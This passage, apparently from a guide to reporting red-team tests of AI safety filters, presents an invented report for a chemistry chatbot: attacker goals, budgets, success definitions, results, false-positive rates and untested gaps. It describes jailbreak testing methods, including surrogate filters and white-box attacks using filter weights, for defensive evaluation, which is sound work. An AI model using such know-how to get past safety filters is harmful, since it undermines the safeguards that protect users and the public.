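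Describing every attack in full is riskier for a deployed safety filter than for an experimental image classifier, because readers could use the description to attack the filter. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, error rates and overall results, but shows the attacks only to authorized reviewers. An operator could do the same, as long as it doesn't choose only friendly reviewers.

The table fills in a report for an invented chatbot that helps chemistry students.

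| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Chatbot with input filter version 4 and output filter version 2, thresholds 0.6 and 0.7, tested in June 2026 through the public website |
| Attacker's goal | One attack that gets detailed answers to at least 8 of 10 harmful questions |
| Knowledge | Public documentation and the usage policy, but not the training data or thresholds |
| Access and feedback | An ordinary account, which shows either an answer or a standard refusal |
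| Surrogates | Any public filter or dataset; testers used five public filters and trained one of their own |
| Budget | 40 hours and 2,000 requests per tester, with account closures switched off |
| Definition of success | At least half the detail of an answer from the unfiltered model, according to an automated judge; two chemists checked 200 verdicts and disagreed with 9 |
| Testers | 30 people with experience of attacking chatbots, working separately for a prize |
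| Result | No tester reached 8 questions, so the 95% upper bound is 9.5% per tester; the best attack answered 4 |
| Fixed prompts | 6 of 300 published attacks produced a detailed answer |
| Checks on the attacks | With the filters off, the best attack answered 9 questions; a tester with the filters' weights also answered 9 with the filters on |
| False positives | 42 of 20,000 harmless requests (0.21%), but 31 of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions (3.1%) |
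| Cost | 4% more computing and 0.2 seconds more before the first word |
| Not tested | Groups sharing results, efforts longer than 40 hours, pictures, and harmful projects split across accounts |

This report supports the modest claim that fewer than one in ten attackers of the stated kind would find a universal attack within 40 hours. If 1,000 customers made the same effort, as many as 95 successes would be consistent with the result, and any of the successful customers could publish the attack. The successful white-box test shows how much depends on keeping the weights secret, but it doesn't contradict the claim. The high false-positive rate on chemistry questions would matter more to this company's customers than the overall rate of 0.21%.

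The operator would need about 300 testers and 12,000 hours of work to lower the upper bound to 1%. It might learn more for less money by giving a few skilled testers several months and access to the filters' scores. Either way, the operator would have to repeat at least part of the test after retraining a filter or changing a threshold, because the report covers only the versions the testers attacked.
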